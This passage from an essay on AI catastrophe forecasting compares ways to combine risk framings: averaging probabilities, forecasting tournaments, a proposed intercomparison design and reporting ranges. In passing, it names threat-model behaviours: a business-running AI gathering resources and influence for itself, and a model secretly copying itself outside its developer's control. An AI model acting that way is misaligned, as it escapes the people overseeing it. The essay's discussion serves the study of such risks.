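The objection is convincing when the average is a date or a description of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The midpoint is about 2250, which would be a poor date for either group to plan around.

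An average of probabilities is easier to defend because it doesn't describe a possible world. If two theories are equally likely to be correct, the average of their probabilities is the right one to bet on, even though neither theory gives that probability.

The average has to combine the theories' final answers, not their parts. Suppose that under the first theory, powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving soon and society has a 60% chance of failing to cope with it, so the risk is 54%. Under the second, both chances are 10%, so the risk is 1%. The average risk is 27.5%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 35%, whose product is only 17.5%. That calculation combines one theory's view of AI with the other's view of society, the inconsistent mixture that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

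### The case for working in depth

Someone who keeps several framings in mind may never understand any of them well. In his essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky writes that people who rely on cluster thinking often have sensible views on subjects they know little about, but improve less as they study them. People who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions at first but eventually understand the subject better. He thinks this deeper understanding includes the ability to make good predictions in very unfamiliar situations, where past patterns are no guide. Advanced AI may be such a situation. His evidence is his experience working with both kinds of people, which is much weaker than an experiment.

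Nate Soares makes a related argument about plans in *Dive in*. He imagines Alice, who has a long and hopeless plan to change the world by becoming president of the United Nations, and Bob, who sees that it won't work and waits for a better plan. Soares would bet on Alice, because she will learn what is wrong with her plan by acting on it and then find better ones, while Bob will learn little by waiting. His real example is GiveWell, whose founders started by evaluating charities for global health and poverty and later moved on to work that he considers much more valuable.

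In alignment research, a specific story can likewise suggest what to do next. Hubinger's third threat model implies that a system trained to run a business for a long time would start gathering resources and influence for itself. Researchers can try to produce this behavior in the laboratory by deliberately training a model that is likely to go wrong and then studying it. Hubinger wants to do this before the problem appears in commercial systems. By contrast, the *Threat Model Literature Review* says that Carlsmith's more general argument makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

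But Alice's plan improves because she keeps correcting it against real-world results. An estimate that humanity has a 5% chance of losing control by 2070 can be checked against very little evidence before then. Soares's argument therefore supports using one detailed framing to choose experiments more than it supports trusting that framing's estimate of the total risk.

Karnofsky similarly distinguishes promoting a new idea from acting on it. He thinks most new ideas are flawed but often contain an important insight, so promoting them is valuable if it leads other people to test and refine them. Quietly acting on an untested idea may do more harm than good.

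The case for depth is also compatible with variety across the field, because different researchers can specialise in different framings and someone else can combine their conclusions, as Tetlock did with his hedgehogs' forecasts.

### What an intercomparison of framings would need

The framings would have to address the same task before anyone could test whether combining them helps. New fields can organise comparisons on a shared task fairly quickly. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) describes one for AI models that simulate the weather and climate. All participating groups, including NVIDIA and Google Research, use the same benchmark experiment and dataset.

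For AI risk, the organisers would have to fix at least five things:

- The system: a particular model, where its developer uses it, and what it has permission to do.
- The event and deadline: for example, whether the model secretly copies itself outside the company's control by the end of 2028.
- The other questions: a common list, including some with answers within months so that the organisers can score them.
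- The procedure: each team submits its answers and reasoning before it sees anyone else's.
- The shared assumptions: each team lists the evidence, earlier work and unproven claims it relies on, and the organisers record which of these appear more than once.

It would also help if several teams used each framing and the organisers assigned people to framings at random. Suppose three teams that use Carlsmith's premises give 2%, 9% and 30%, and three that use a list of threat models give a similar spread. The disagreement would then come mostly from the people rather than the framings. Climate scientists similarly run the same model repeatedly to separate variation between runs from differences between models.

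Teams would also need permission to leave a question blank and explain why. Otherwise the organisers would be inventing numbers for framings like that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject some of the questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project came fairly close to this design. Everyone used the same definition and deadline, and by the end the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet their median estimates ended close to where they started, at 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

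However, the project compared groups of people rather than framings. The Institute notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and suggests that future work identify these schools of thought and study how they affect the forecasts. It also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, which is a good reason to collect written answers before any discussion.

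Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, presents an interactive tree of questions whose answers lead toward or away from catastrophe. Users enter a probability at each branch, and the tool compares two people's answers and identifies the questions that matter most to their disagreement. This makes it easy to compare numbers, but everyone has to use the same tree. Someone who thinks the tree leaves out the main danger can't show this by changing a probability. An intercomparison would have to let teams submit their own structures and require them to agree only on the final event.

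### Four ways to use several framings

People who accept most of these objections can still disagree about what to do.

One option is to average the risk estimates from the different framings. A government that divides a budget between AI and other dangers will implicitly use some estimate of each risk if nobody provides one. An average limits the influence of any one framing, and its squared error is never larger than the expected squared error of picking a framing at random. Defenders of averaging can accept that the weights are rough, because choosing one framing means giving it a weight of 100%. The drawback is that averaging can make a guess look like a measurement.

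Others would report the range. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three views of where AI is heading, explains why they diverge and advises policymakers to act despite the uncertainty. A range works well when a policy makes sense across all of it. For example, supporters of *AI 2027* and of Narayanan and Kapoor's view agree that AI companies should be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should check their systems and that AI should not control critical infrastructure. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that a 1% chance of a disaster that killed most of humanity would justify the same response as a 25% chance. But a range is less useful for expensive measures, and a single extreme framing can make it too wide to help.

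A more modest approach uses several framings only to find overlooked failures. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) recommends considering several scenarios because a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power. Someone with a single framing might miss this conflict. This method needs no probabilities, so most of the objections to averaging don't apply to it. But it only lists dangers, without showing which deserve the most money and attention.

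The last option is to build one best model. If another framing reveals a missing cause or a way for humanity to recover, supporters of this approach can add it to the model and work out how it interacts with everything else, whereas an average keeps each framing's omissions. A single explicit model also gives critics specific claims to challenge. Safety engineers continue to develop methods for this approach. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much confidence a structured safety argument provides from how it breaks down its claims.

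Hurricane forecasters learned how good Google DeepMind's model was by scoring it on many storms, but the developers of a model of AI catastrophe would have no such record to show that theirs was the best. They would also have to either choose between theories that can't all be true or give each theory a probability. The second option would mean averaging framings inside the model.
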